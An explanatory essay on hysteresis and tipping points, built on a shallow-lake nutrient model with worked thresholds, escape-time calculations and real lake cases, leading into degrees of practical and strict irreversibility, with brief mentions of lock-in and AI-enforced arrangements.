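# Hysteresis and tipping points as models of practical irreversibility

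## What is hysteresis, and why can undoing a change take more than causing it?

Hysteresis is the dependence of a system's present state on its past conditions. A system with hysteresis changes when an outside pressure reaches one level, and changes back only when the pressure reaches a different level. Restoring the old conditions may therefore fail to restore the old state. The word comes from nineteenth-century physics. Ecologists adopted the idea in the 1970s to explain why some fish stocks and grazing lands did not recover after people stopped damaging them. Researchers have since applied it to ice sheets, unemployment, new technologies and political change.

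### Two states of one lake

A shallow lake is the standard example. It usually has clear water and abundant bottom plants in its natural condition. As farms and towns add nutrients, the water hardly changes for a long time. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how the lake abruptly turns murky and loses most of its plants once nutrients pass a critical level. Cutting nutrients back to the level just before the collapse often does not bring the plants back. In Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, the bottom vegetation collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. It returned in the 1990s, after a long reduction had brought phosphorus well below the level at which the vegetation had collapsed.

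This happens because each condition of the lake maintains itself. In clear water, light reaches the bottom, so plants can grow there. The plants hold the sediment down, take nutrients out of the water, and shelter *Daphnia*, water fleas that eat algae, from fish. All of this keeps the water clear enough for light to reach the plants.

Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes the same lake when it is murky. Too little light reaches the bottom for plants to establish themselves. Waves and foraging fish stir up the bare sediment. With no plants to hide among, *Daphnia* become too scarce to control the algae. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, add that dead algae enrich the sediment, which releases phosphorus back into the water when oxygen runs low, so a murky lake supplies part of its own nutrients.

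The *state* of a system is the condition we care about, here the murkiness of the water. A *driver* is an outside condition that pushes on the state, here the nutrient input. A *feedback* is a loop of cause and effect in which a change in the state leads to effects that enlarge or dampen that change. Researchers call a feedback that enlarges the change "positive", even when its effects are harmful.

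Positive feedback makes a change run away only if the feedback is strong enough. Abrams and colleagues measure this strength by the loop gain *g*, the factor by which a small change in the state is multiplied each time it goes round the loop. If *g* is below 1, the change shrinks with each round and dies away. If *g* is above 1, the change keeps growing by itself until something else limits it.

Scheffer and colleagues show how two lake states can follow from three assumptions: murkiness rises with nutrients, plants reduce murkiness, and plants disappear above some critical murkiness. A graph of murkiness against nutrients therefore has two lines, one for a lake with plants and a higher one for a lake without them. At very low nutrient levels, even the lake without plants is clear enough for them to grow back. Plants die when nutrient levels are very high, because the water is too murky even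 with plants reducing the murkiness. At levels in between, a lake can be in either state, depending on whether it already has plants.

The usual picture is a ball in a landscape of valleys. The ball's position is the state, and the driver shapes the land. Two valleys represent two *alternative stable states*, each of which can persist under the same value of the driver. A state's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting positions from which the ball rolls into that valley, and the hilltop between the valleys is the boundary of both basins. As nutrient input rises, the clear-water valley shrinks. When the input reaches the *forward threshold*, that valley vanishes and the ball rolls into the murky one. Lowering the input a little brings the clear-water valley back, but the ball stays in the murky valley until that one vanishes too, at the *reversal threshold*. Hysteresis is the gap between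 these two thresholds, together with its consequence that within the gap the lake's state depends on its history.

The word "stable" is used loosely here, since lakes change with the seasons and slowly fill with sediment. Scheffer and Carpenter, in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, prefer the terms "regime" or "attractor". "Stable" does no harm as long as readers don't take it to mean unchanging.

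A *tipping point* is a level at which a small further push sets off a large, self-reinforcing change. Writers disagree about what else the term requires. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) allows for tipping points that are neither abrupt nor irreversible. A later paper by Abrams and colleagues makes persistence part of the definition, meaning that the system will not go back by itself when the driver returns to the value at which it tipped, though outside intervention may still bring it back. The wider definition is useful because it separates whether a change reinforces itself once started from whether anyone can undo it.

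Scheffer and Carpenter require a driver to be independent of the system's state, or to respond so slowly that one can treat it as fixed while the state settles. Nutrient input from farms is therefore a driver, but light at the lake bottom is not, because the plants themselves change it. Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in *Alternative stable states in ecology*, give the example of a fishery. Fishing is a driver if boats take fish at a rate that has little to do with the size of the stock, but if crews respond quickly to how many fish there are, fishing is part of the state and there is no external driver to vary. What counts as quick depends on how slowly the driver changes. The Sahara's vegetation may have taken a century to collapse about five thousand years ago, but Scheffer and Carpenter count that as fast because the driver was a slow change in the Earth's orbit.

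### From iron wire to lakes

The physicist James Alfred Ewing coined the word "hysteresis" for a lag he observed in a stretched iron wire. He gradually loaded and then unloaded the wire while tracking its thermoelectric quality, the way it turns temperature differences into voltage. Changes in this quality lagged behind changes in load, so the loading and unloading curves enclosed a wide area. In *On effects of retentiveness in the magnetisation of iron and steel*, written from Tokyo in March 1882, Ewing proposed to look for the same effect in magnetism. The loop that iron's magnetisation traces as a magnetic field rises and falls has been the textbook case of hysteresis ever since.

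Holling (1973) brought the idea into ecology in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, objecting that ecologists studied populations close to a single equilibrium and so learned little about what happens far from it. Holling collected cases in which a population did not recover. Before 1930, crews on the North American Great Lakes intensively fished the sturgeon, the herring of Lake Erie and the whitefish of Lake Huron. Catches stayed high for a long time and then collapsed. Even after fishing eased, none of the stocks showed any sign of returning to its earlier abundance. This was surprising for herring and whitefish, but less so for sturgeon, which grow slowly and mature late. Pollution is a poor explanation for at least the herring, which declined in the early 1920s, before the worst deterioration of the water. Holling concluded that fishing had moved the population out of one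 "domain of attraction" and into another.

Holling also distinguished *stability* from *resilience*, which people often confuse. Stability is the ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance, and resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb while its basic relationships stay the same. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Holling admitted that the sample of cases was biased and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely.

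Paige, Patterson and Hastings (2026) trace the later history in *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems*. In 1977, the theorist Robert May used the mathematics of stability to treat grazing, harvesting, insect pests and human parasites within one framework. In 2001, Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the evidence from lakes, reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans, and provided a model that fits on one line. Researchers still dispute how well real ecosystems match that model, even for lakes.

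*Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of society, such as its form of government. (Abrams and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any failure of a system to return to its earlier state when the driver does.) An *AI-enforced arrangement* is a law, constitution, treaty or regime upheld by AI systems that were built for that purpose and do most of its surveillance, policing or defence. Hysteresis might contribute to lock-in, but neither implies the other. A society could reverse a change that showed hysteresis if it could reach the reversal threshold, and an event could make many outcomes unlikely without involving a threshold.

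### The minimal model

The model of Scheffer and colleagues describes how fast some unwanted quantity *x* grows or shrinks:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · x^p / (x^p + h^p)

For a lake, *x* stands for the nutrients suspended in algae, which make the water murky. The first term, *a*, is the driver, the nutrient load from outside. The second term, *bx*, is the loss of nutrients from the water, which is proportional to the amount there, at a rate *b*. The last term is recycling inside the lake, which can supply at most *r*. The fraction beside *r* works as a switch. It is close to 0 when *x* is far below the level *h*, one half when *x* equals *h*, and close to 1 when *x* is far above *h*. The exponent *p* sets how sharply the switch turns. The same equation can describe a drying landscape, with *x* as bare soil, *a* as the destruction of vegetation, *b* as the rate at which plants recolonise, and *r*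 as erosion.

Without recycling (*r* = 0), the lake has a single equilibrium, at *x* = *a*/*b*. Halving the load therefore halves the equilibrium murkiness, whatever the lake's earlier state.

With recycling, write *f*(*x*) for the fraction. The lake is in equilibrium when dx/dt is zero, which means

a = bx − r · f(x).

This gives the one load that would hold the lake at any given level of murkiness. If the right-hand side always rises with *x*, each load also has only one murkiness. But if it rises, falls and then rises again, some loads occur at three values of *x*, and a graph of murkiness against load folds back on itself like a flattened S. The slope of the right-hand side is *b* − *r* · *f*′(*x*), where *f*′ is the steepness of the switch. The slope is negative wherever *r* · *f*′(*x*) exceeds *b*, so the curve folds only if the largest value of *r* · *f*′(*x*) is greater than *b*,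 the condition Scheffer and colleagues state.

It is also the loop-gain condition in another form. A small increase in murkiness raises recycling by *r* · *f*′(*x*) times that increase. Since removal works at rate *b*, the extra recycling can sustain *r* · *f*′(*x*)/*b* times the original increase. This ratio is the gain *g*, and the curve folds when *g* exceeds 1 somewhere along it.

If *b*, *r* and *h* all equal 1 and *p* equals 8, the switch is sharp. The maximum value of *f*′ is about 2.03, which is above 1, so the curve folds. The turning points lie where *f*′ equals 1, at *x* ≈ 0.77 and *x* ≈ 1.20. The equilibrium formula gives the corresponding loads, 0.66 and 0.39.

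A clear lake starts at a load of 0.20, where its murkiness, *x*, is also about 0.20, and the load rises slowly. Murkiness increases gradually, to 0.50 at a load of 0.50 and 0.71 at a load of 0.65. When the load reaches about 0.66, murkiness is 0.77 and the clear equilibrium disappears. With hardly any further increase in load, murkiness more than doubles, to 1.64.

The authorities then cut the load. When it is back at 0.65, the lake is still murky, with a murkiness of 1.63. At 0.50 the murkiness is 1.45, though the lake was clear at the same load on the way up. The murky equilibrium disappears only when the load falls to about 0.39, and murkiness then drops from 1.20 to 0.39. To clear the lake, the authorities have had to cut nutrient input by about two-fifths from the tipping load.

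In between, the lake has three equilibria. The middle one is unstable because just above it recycling exceeds removal and *x* grows, while just below it the reverse happens. It is therefore the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

| Load *a* | Clear state | Boundary | Murky state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | none | none |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
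| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 1.63 |
| 0.70 | none | none | 1.68 |

The table also shows why a lake can look healthy shortly before it tips. As the load rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the clear state moves by only 0.21, so the water becomes only somewhat cloudier. But the lake loses most of its resilience, because the distance from the clear state to the boundary, which is the size of sudden disturbance the lake can absorb, falls from 0.50 to 0.11.

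### Two things that look like hysteresis

A steep response is one of them. Suppose the switch is gentler, with *p* = 3, and everything else in the model stays the same. The greatest steepness is now 0.84, so the gain never reaches 1 and the curve does not fold. Murkiness still nearly doubles, from 0.53 to 1.00, when the nutrient load rises modestly from 0.40 to 0.50, and a person watching the water might well call this a collapse. But if the load returns to 0.40, murkiness returns to 0.53 along the same path. Both kinds of behaviour can occur in similar places. Scheffer and colleagues note that shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis while deeper lakes may respond smoothly.

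Slow recovery can also be mistaken for hysteresis. Holling described lakes into which towns had poured sewage for a time before diverting it elsewhere. The lakes then returned towards a less extreme condition, but only gradually, because nutrients had built up in the sediment. Such a lake has one stable state for each load but takes a long time to reach it. Holding the load at its old value and waiting would distinguish the two cases. The slow lake would eventually recover, while a lake with hysteresis would stay murky as long as the load remained between its thresholds and nothing else disturbed it.

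In practice, waiting to see whether a system recovers is a weak test, because a system close to a threshold moves very slowly. In the worked example, cutting the murky lake's load to 0.38, just under the reversal threshold, makes recovery certain. But *x* lingers around 1.2, where removal barely exceeds recycling, and recovery takes roughly twenty units of time, where one unit is the natural timescale of removal (1/*b*). Someone who checked after ten units would find the lake still near 1.2 and could reasonably decide that the cut had failed. They would see much the same thing at a load of 0.40, but in that case the lake would not recover.

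### Ways to tip

In the worked example, the lake tips because the driver slowly passes the forward threshold. This is called bifurcation-induced tipping. A bifurcation is a value of the driver at which the number or character of the equilibria changes. Here, the lake's current equilibrium disappears, so the lake has to move to a different state.

A shock can also tip a system while its current stable state still exists. The driver doesn't change, but the shock pushes the system across the boundary of that state's basin. Scheffer and colleagues write that a clear lake can turn murky this way when herbicide kills the plants, pesticide kills the *Daphnia*, or the water level rises. Ecologists call a brief disturbance a pulse and a lasting change in conditions a press. Small random disturbances can also add up and carry the system across the boundary, which is called noise-induced tipping. Lenton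 and colleagues point out that a system subject to both noise and a steady push usually tips before it reaches the forward threshold.

Gradual changes and sudden shocks often act together, but people tend to notice only the shock. At Lake Apopka in Florida, farming on the surrounding land gradually made the lake more vulnerable to nutrients. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out the water plants, which probably triggered the collapse in water quality. Scheffer and colleagues argue that the slow loss of resilience deserves more attention than the hurricane, partly because managers can influence land use but not hurricanes.

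A driver can also tip a system by changing too fast, even if it never reaches a level that would tip the system under slow change. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes this rate-dependent tipping from tipping caused by bifurcations or noise, and shows all three in a simple model of the global climate's energy balance. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The equilibrium and its basin shift as the driver changes, and the system's state needs time to follow. If the shift is quick enough, the state is left outside the basin and moves towards a different equilibrium. Lenton and colleagues give power cuts as an example. Operators switch on power stations to meet rising demand and can keep up with a large rise if it comes slowly, but the same rise can cause a blackout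 if it comes faster than they expect.

The minimal lake model cannot tip in this way. If its load jumps overnight from 0.20 to 0.65, murkiness starts at 0.20, well below the boundary at 0.82, and settles at 0.71. A higher load moves the boundary down towards the clear state, but never past the point where a clear lake already was. In a model with a single variable, a fast rise in the driver is more dangerous than a slow one only if the boundary can move past the old state. Whether fast change is worse than slow change therefore depends on how the basins move, not just on whether the system has hysteresis.

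Undoing a change can be easier when the system responds slowly. Hastings and colleagues observe that quick action may still rescue an ecosystem that has in effect already tipped, if the change is at an early enough stage. Researchers have made this point about coral reefs in particular. In the lake model, if the load steps up from 0.65 to 0.67, just beyond the forward threshold, the clear state no longer exists, but murkiness takes more than ten units of time to rise from 0.71 to 0.90. If managers cut the load to 0.60 before murkiness reaches 0.90, the lake is still inside the clear basin and murkiness settles back to 0.62, so they do not have to bring the load anywhere near 0.39. Once murkiness has passed 0.90, the same cut achieves almost nothing.

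### Ways back

The most obvious way to reverse the change is to move the driver back past the reversal threshold. Lake Veluwe eventually recovered as its nutrient load fell. But the threshold may be far below any level managers had planned for, and in some lakes nutrient recycling is so strong that no cut in nutrient input would be enough.

A shock can also help restoration. The best-known case is killing or removing most of the fish in a murky lake, which Scheffer and colleagues call "shock therapy". With few fish left, *Daphnia* multiply and eat the algae, and less sediment is stirred up. The water clears, light reaches the bottom and plants return. The fish may then recover too, but by then the plants shelter the *Daphnia* and hold down the mud. Whole-lake experiments have shown that one strong, temporary reduction in fish can produce a lasting clear state if the nutrient level is not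 too high.

The table shows why that proviso matters. At a load of 0.70, the lake has no clear state to settle into, so any improvement after the fish removal is temporary. At 0.65, a clear state exists, but murkiness must fall by 0.81 to cross the boundary. The required fall is 0.45 at a load of 0.50 and less than 0.15 at 0.40. In the model, then, a partial cut in nutrients is useful even if it stops short of the reversal threshold, because it reduces the shock needed to clear the lake.

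The effect of a shock can also be harder to undo than to cause. At a load of 0.65, an upward push of 0.11 turns the lake murky, but a later downward push of the same size does not clear it. Beisner and colleagues treat this as related to hysteresis but distinct from it, because the driver has not changed and the unequal effect comes from the unequal width of the basins. The asymmetry can instead favour restoration. At a load of 0.40, the clear state can withstand a push of 0.74, while a much smaller push is enough to clear a murky lake.

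Holling reported a case on land where only changing the state directly seemed to work. Shrubs and trees such as mesquite had invaded cattle country in the western United States, helped by heavy grazing and fire prevention. In a 17-year experiment, researchers varied the intensity of grazing. Once the trees had grown large and dense enough to use up much of the soil moisture, removing the cattle altogether did not bring back the grass, so people had to remove the trees.

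The remaining way back is to weaken the feedback that maintains the unwanted state. In a lake this can mean removing the nutrient-rich sediment, one of the interventions that Abrams and colleagues mention. In the model it means lowering *r*. Lowering *r* from 1 to 0.8 raises the reversal threshold from 0.39 to about 0.55, but the forward threshold only from 0.66 to 0.69. A murky lake at a load of 0.50 is then below its reversal threshold, so it clears without any cut in the load or removal of fish. If *r* later returns to 1, the lake stays clear, because the clear state is also stable at that load. If *r* falls below about 0.49, the fold disappears, and so does the hysteresis. Paige and colleagues recommend targeting the feedbacks for a related reason. When species and their interactions have been lost, the feedbacks that maintained the good state may be missing, and restoring the old conditions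 does not replace them.

This also means that neither threshold is a fixed property of a lake. Each is the value of one driver when everything else is held constant. Abrams and colleagues make the same point about the Amazon rainforest. The critical percentage of deforestation there depends at least on temperature, rainfall and the dry season, though people often quote a single figure. The forest might survive the loss of half its trees under some conditions and collapse after losing a fifth under others.

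### Where ordinary conditions lie

Hysteresis means only that the forward and reversal thresholds differ. Whether undoing a change is harder than causing it depends on the driver's level when nobody is making a special effort to change it. Writers often assume that hysteresis alone makes a change harder to undo, but the driver's usual level depends on the system's surroundings and can't be read from the shape of the curve.

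Three lakes might all follow the worked example, tipping at 0.66 and recovering at 0.39, and differ only in the load they receive from their natural surroundings. The first lies in poor soil and ordinarily receives 0.20, so people must add 0.46 to turn it murky. When they stop, the load falls back to 0.20, far below the recovery threshold, and the lake recovers without further help, even though it has as much hysteresis as the other two.

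The second lake ordinarily receives a load of 0.45, and an extra 0.21 tips it into a murky state. It stays murky when the load returns to 0.45, so people must cut the load a further 0.06 to restore it. That is a real obstacle, but 0.06 below the ordinary load is still a smaller departure than the 0.21 above it that tipped the lake.

The third lake lies in rich soil and has an ordinary load of 0.60. It tips after an addition of only 0.06, and people must then cut the load to 0.21 below its ordinary level to restore the lake. Most people have this case in mind when they hear the word hysteresis. By this measure, reversal takes a larger push than tipping only when ordinary conditions are closer to the forward threshold than to the reversal threshold, which in this example means a load above about 0.52.

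The Greenland ice sheet is an example with much larger stakes. Lenton and colleagues explain that some amount of global warming would commit it to irreversible loss, because as the surface melts it sinks into warmer air and melts further. If the ice were gone, returning to the temperature at which the loss began would not regrow it. The planet would have to be colder than it was before industrialisation. Today's ice sheet is left over from the last ice age, and the climate of recent centuries lies between the two thresholds, cold enough for the existing ice sheet to persist but too warm for a new one to form.

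The gap between the thresholds makes a murky lake harder to restore, but it can also help a restored lake stay clear. A lake that has recovered at 0.39 stays clear if the load rises back to 0.45 or 0.50, and turns murky again only when the load reaches 0.66. Its managers can therefore stop the special effort that brought the lake back, as long as the load under ordinary conditions is below 0.66. In a lake with a steep but reversible response, they would have no such margin and would have to keep the load down indefinitely.

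Equal changes in the driver can also cost different amounts. A farmer whose fertiliser runs off into a lake may pay nothing for the first 0.06 of extra load, while a town may pay a great deal to remove the same amount. Reversing a change can therefore cost more than causing it, even where reversal requires a smaller change in the driver or the system has no hysteresis.

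## When is a change practically irreversible, and when is reversal strictly impossible?

A large enough cut in nutrients clears the water in each of the three lakes just described, but not in some real lakes. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, sorted over-enriched lakes into three classes by how they respond when people reduce the input of phosphorus, usually the most important nutrient. A reversible lake recovers immediately and in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake recovers only after an extreme cut that lasts for some time. An irreversible lake does not recover through lower phosphorus input at all.

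"Irreversible" here means only that one measure cannot restore the lake on its own. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) restates the classes and adds that restoring an irreversible lake also takes other interventions.

It can be hard to tell which class a lake belongs to. Lake Washington, beside Seattle, improved noticeably within a year of the region diverting almost all its sewage in 1967. At Shagawa Lake in Minnesota, a new treatment plant cut incoming phosphorus by more than 80 per cent in 1973, but the sediment kept releasing phosphorus, heavy summer blooms of algae continued, and the lake had still not recovered eighteen years later. It might have been irreversible in the 1999 sense, hysteretic, or only slow to recover. In the lecture *Ecological Economics of Water Quality*, Carpenter observes that deep lakes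 that flush quickly and hold little phosphorus in their sediment are likely to recover, but says only that reversal "has failed (so far)" in some of the others.

### A lake that no cut in nutrients can clear

The minimal model produces all three classes if one number changes. In the worked example the removal rate *b* was 1. Suppose that water leaves the lake more slowly, so that *b* is 0.6, and keep *r* = *h* = 1 and *p* = 8. The equilibrium formula becomes

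a = 0.6x − f(x).

The curve turns where the steepness of the switch equals 0.6, at *x* ≈ 0.70 and *x* ≈ 1.30. The first turning point gives a forward threshold of about 0.37, so this lake tips at little more than half the load that tipped the original one. At the second, the lake loses 0.6 × 1.30 = 0.78 and recycles 0.89, so the reversal threshold is 0.78 − 0.89, or about −0.11.

A lake's phosphorus input cannot be negative. Even if no phosphorus entered, recycling alone would hold the murkiness at 1.63 indefinitely. With the other settings fixed, whether a lake is reversible, hysteretic or irreversible depends only on *b*. Above about 2.03, the greatest steepness of the switch, the curve does not fold and the lake is reversible. Between about 0.69 and 2.03, the reversal threshold is positive and the lake is hysteretic. Below about 0.69, the threshold is negative, so no cut in input is enough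 to reverse the change.

Yet the lake with *b* = 0.6 still has a clear state. At zero input, the murky state is at 1.63 and the boundary between the two basins is at 1.08, so a shock that lowers murkiness to just below 1.08, a reduction of about a third, is enough for the lake to become clear. At an input of 0.20, the murky state is at 1.99 and the boundary is at 0.93, so the shock must remove more than half of the murkiness.

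Managers could also raise *b*, for example by flushing the lake with cleaner water. If *b* returns to 1, the reversal threshold rises back to 0.39, and a lake with a load of 0.20 clears without a shock. As with a temporary cut in recycling, the lake then stays clear even if *b* falls back to 0.6. Even the negative threshold has a physical meaning. A load of −0.11 would mean that people were steadily removing nutrients from the water, perhaps by harvesting algae, and the model allows this.

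Managers in the Netherlands have had to use several of these measures. According to Ibelings (2007), a national policy begun in 1980 greatly reduced phosphorus and algae in most Dutch lakes, but the water in many of them did not become clearer. Managers also flushed many lakes or changed their fish stocks. In one lake, recovery stalled until the number of bream, a bottom-feeding fish, fell.

Whether a murky lake counts as irreversible depends on which interventions are available and who can use them. A national water authority may be able to flush the lake or buy out its fishing rights, while the people who live on the shore can do neither. A change is *practically irreversible* if it could be reversed in principle, but no one with a motive to reverse it has the means or the time. It is *strictly irreversible* if no available or future intervention could restore the earlier state.

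### Recovery that outlasts the people who want it

Whether a change is practically irreversible can depend on how much time is allowed for its reversal. Carpenter modelled the phosphorus that reaches Lake Mendota, in Madison, Wisconsin, from surrounding farmland, where decades of fertiliser and manure have built up a large store in the soil. UW–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* (2005) reported the result: people took about 60 years to make many lakes eutrophic, and recovery may take a thousand years even under the best circumstances.

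The delay arises because farmers control how much fertiliser they apply, but the lake responds to runoff from soil that already holds excess phosphorus. Only a little of that phosphorus washes out each year, but it is enough to feed the algae. For illustration, if runoff removed a thousandth of the excess each year and farmers stopped adding to it today, half would still be in the soil in about 690 years. In Carpenter's model, Lake Mendota could tip into a far worse state even after all new phosphorus had stopped. A lake can therefore cross the forward threshold many years after the decision that leads to the crossing.

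Other estimates are shorter. A study by Elena Bennett estimated that phosphorus in the Mendota watershed's soil would take more than 260 years to fall to its 1974 level if over-fertilising stopped immediately. Jeppesen and colleagues reviewed 35 lakes around the world where phosphorus input had fallen. Phosphorus released from the sediment delayed recovery, but in most lakes the phosphorus in the water settled at a new level within 10 to 15 years.

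These findings can be reconciled. The input to Jeppesen's lakes had already fallen, so only the store in the sediment remained to run down, while the store in the soil around Lake Mendota keeps the input high. The records Jeppesen reviewed also covered 5 to 35 years, too short to reveal a delay of centuries. But the figures of 260 and 1,000 years come from calculations, and nobody has observed a lake for long enough to check them.

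Results are more mixed in a newer model of Lake Mendota, described in Hinterthuer (2024), *Researchers Identify Five "Phases of Recovery" for a Nutrient Polluted Lake*. Paul Hanson's team used four decades of data to simulate drastic cuts in phosphorus. The water became clearer right away, but heavy algal growth and oxygen-starved deep water persisted for decades, and in some runs for more than a century, before improvement sped up. The lake responds quickly if judged by clarity, but someone concerned about the fish that need oxygen in deep water might give up on it during this lag, which is a normal part of recovery.

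The thousand years also depends on how people manage the land around the lake. Carpenter described this kind of pollution as not reversible "unless there are substantial changes in soil management". Reducing erosion would help most. Farmers could also stop importing phosphorus in fertiliser and cattle feed, and landowners could restore wetlands and plant wider buffers along streams. A technology for removing phosphorus from over-enriched soil would shorten the wait further, but it still needed developing in 2005. The change is practically irreversible for a resident who wants clean water within a lifetime and can't influence farming, but it may not be for an institution that lasts for centuries or controls the farmland.

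### Waiting for luck

Random disturbances can tip a clear lake, and they can also tip a murky one back. A state that lasts a long time but that a large enough disturbance can end is called *metastable*. Its *escape time* is the average time before random disturbances carry the system out of it. In 1940 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers, who was studying chemical reactions, worked out how this time depends on the strength of the disturbances:

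T ≈ C · exp(ΔU / D)

In the picture of the ball and the valleys, ΔU is the barrier, the height of the hilltop above the valley floor. *D* is the noise strength, half the variance that random pushes would add to the state per unit of time if nothing pulled it back. *C* depends on how sharply the valley and the hilltop curve, and usually matters much less than the exponential.

If the barrier is 5 times the noise, the exponential is about 148. If the noise halves, the ratio becomes 10 and the exponential rises to about 22,000. Halving the noise can therefore make a state last about 150 times as long on average.

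The original lake, with *b* = 1, has almost exactly these ratios at a load of 0.50. The barrier, about 0.050, is the total pull back towards clear water that the lake must overcome between the clear state, at murkiness 0.50, and the boundary, at 1.00. *C* is about 6.5. If *D* is 0.01, random pushes would typically move murkiness by 0.14 in one unit of time, and the clear state lasts just under a thousand units on average. Halving *D* reduces the typical push only from 0.14 to 0.10, but increases the clear state's average duration to about 140,000 units.

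The same calculation applies to recovery. With *D* at 0.01 and a load of 0.60, the murky state has a barrier of 0.089 and lasts about 50,000 time units. At a load of 0.50, the barrier is 0.033 and the state lasts about 190 units. Cutting the load from 0.60 to 0.50 therefore shortens the expected wait for recovery in a noisy lake more than two-hundredfold. A manager who considered only thresholds would miss this benefit, because 0.50 is still well above the reversal threshold of 0.39.

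The formula assumes many small, independent pushes and a landscape that keeps its shape. Real lakes also suffer hurricanes and fish kills, and one large shock can shift a lake out of a state that small pushes would almost never end. A lake's surroundings will also change over 140,000 years. An escape time that long suggests that something other than small random pushes will end the state first. The calculation still shows that an arrangement can last much longer if someone suppresses small disturbances, as AI systems that enforce a regime might.

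An *absorbing state* is one that a system can enter but has zero probability of leaving. A state with a one-in-a-million chance of ending each year is not absorbing, and it lasts a million years on average. An observer could hardly distinguish it from an absorbing state over a century, but over a billion years it would almost certainly end. The standard example of an absorbing state is a population of zero. A population of ten may recover with a run of good years, but a population of zero has no animals left to breed, and only animals from outside can restart it. Other states are nearly absorbing. For example, people might rediscover a craft that nobody alive can teach, but the chance in any one year is small.

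Absorbing states matter even when a system is unlikely to enter one in any given year. A system with a 1 per cent chance of entering one each year has a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a century, and a more than 99 per cent chance within five centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, uses this reasoning to argue that societies will probably stabilise some of their features eventually. The reasoning works only if the yearly chance does not fall too quickly. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total chance over all time would stay below 2 per cent.

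### Degrees of irreversibility

The cases so far fall into an order, according to what would have to happen for the earlier state to return.

| Kind of change | What would restore the earlier state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed recovery | Time, with the driver back at an acceptable level | Algae in Hanson's model of Lake Mendota |
| Reachable reversal threshold | Moving the driver back further than the level at which the system tipped | Lake Veluwe |
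| Threshold out of reach | A level of the driver that no one who wants reversal can bring about | The Greenland ice sheet, if it melted |
| Closed to one intervention | A different kind of intervention | The model lake with *b* = 0.6 |
| Strictly irreversible | Nothing | See below |

The order of the rows does not show how difficult a change is to reverse. Removing the fish from a lake that no nutrient cut can clear may cost far less than halving the phosphorus entering a hysteretic lake. Practical irreversibility can also fall under several rows. A change is always practically irreversible if the threshold for reversing it is out of reach. It is also practically irreversible if recovery takes longer than anyone concerned can wait, or if one intervention cannot restore the lake and nobody can afford the others.

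A change can also move between rows while the system itself stays the same. It moves up when someone invents a new tool or a more powerful actor starts to care, and down when the people who wanted reversal die, lose office or lose the equipment they needed. The word "irreversible" is therefore not very informative unless the writer adds for whom, by what means and by when.

### Does anything belong in the last row?

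In the literal sense, no past state ever returns. The plants that spread through Lake Veluwe in the 1990s were not the ones that died a generation earlier, and nothing can change the fact that the lake was once murky. People who want a change reversed usually want a certain kind of condition back, and whether they can have it often depends on how they describe it. Hanson's simulated lake ends up with moderate nutrients and fewer problems, which counts as recovery for a swimmer but not for someone who wants the lake as it was before farming.

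Extinction is the most familiar candidate for a strictly irreversible change. Once the last member of a species has died, no change in hunting, habitat or climate can bring the species back. If people have kept living cells or a good copy of the genome, a future laboratory might produce animals very like the lost ones. But these animals would have had no parents of their own kind to learn from, so whether the species has returned depends on whether people also wanted that learning back. If a species left no usable genetic material, its loss is strictly irreversible under any definition of return.

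Human extinction raises the same question. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more than 50 per cent likely that another species would develop intelligence and technology and rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no such species appeared, he thinks there would still be around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos. Together, the two estimates imply at least a three-in-four chance that some civilisation would end up here.

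On this view, human extinction is strictly irreversible for humanity, but the absence of civilisation that follows may be only a very long delay. The estimates can only be guesses because we know of only one species that has built a technological civilisation. They also cover only whether another civilisation would replace ours. MacAskill points out that anyone who still wants to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-term future must believe that the replacements would not be much better than we are. Either way, the change would be practically irreversible for humans, because nobody who wanted them back would be alive to act.

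Records that seem destroyed may still be recoverable. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 turned a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum into lumps of charcoal. For centuries, most attempts to unroll the scrolls broke them apart, and a sensible person could have concluded that the texts were lost. Researchers have since used X-ray scans and ink-detecting software to read passages from scrolls that are still rolled up. By contrast, if someone burns the only copy of a letter and scatters the ash, the information leaves as smoke, heat and light. Some of that light escapes into space, where no one can overtake it. This loss is as strict as any on Earth, but only because there was a single copy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if people store data in many separate places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action can destroy all of it.

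Cosmic expansion gives the clearest case of strict impossibility. Because the expansion is accelerating, a spacecraft or a beam of light that left today could never reach galaxies more than roughly 16 billion light-years away, and more galaxies pass out of reach all the time. Neither effort nor waiting would help, because nothing can travel through space faster than light. This conclusion still depends on a theory of how the expansion will continue. If the acceleration weakened enough in the distant future, some of those galaxies might come within reach again.

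One can show that a change is practically irreversible by listing the people who want it undone and checking what they are able to do. Showing that it is strictly irreversible requires ruling out every tool that anyone will ever build, which a record of failed attempts cannot do. Few of the changes that people call irreversible meet this standard, apart from the destruction of unique things and changes that the laws of physics make impossible to reverse.

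### Rulers who could change course but will not

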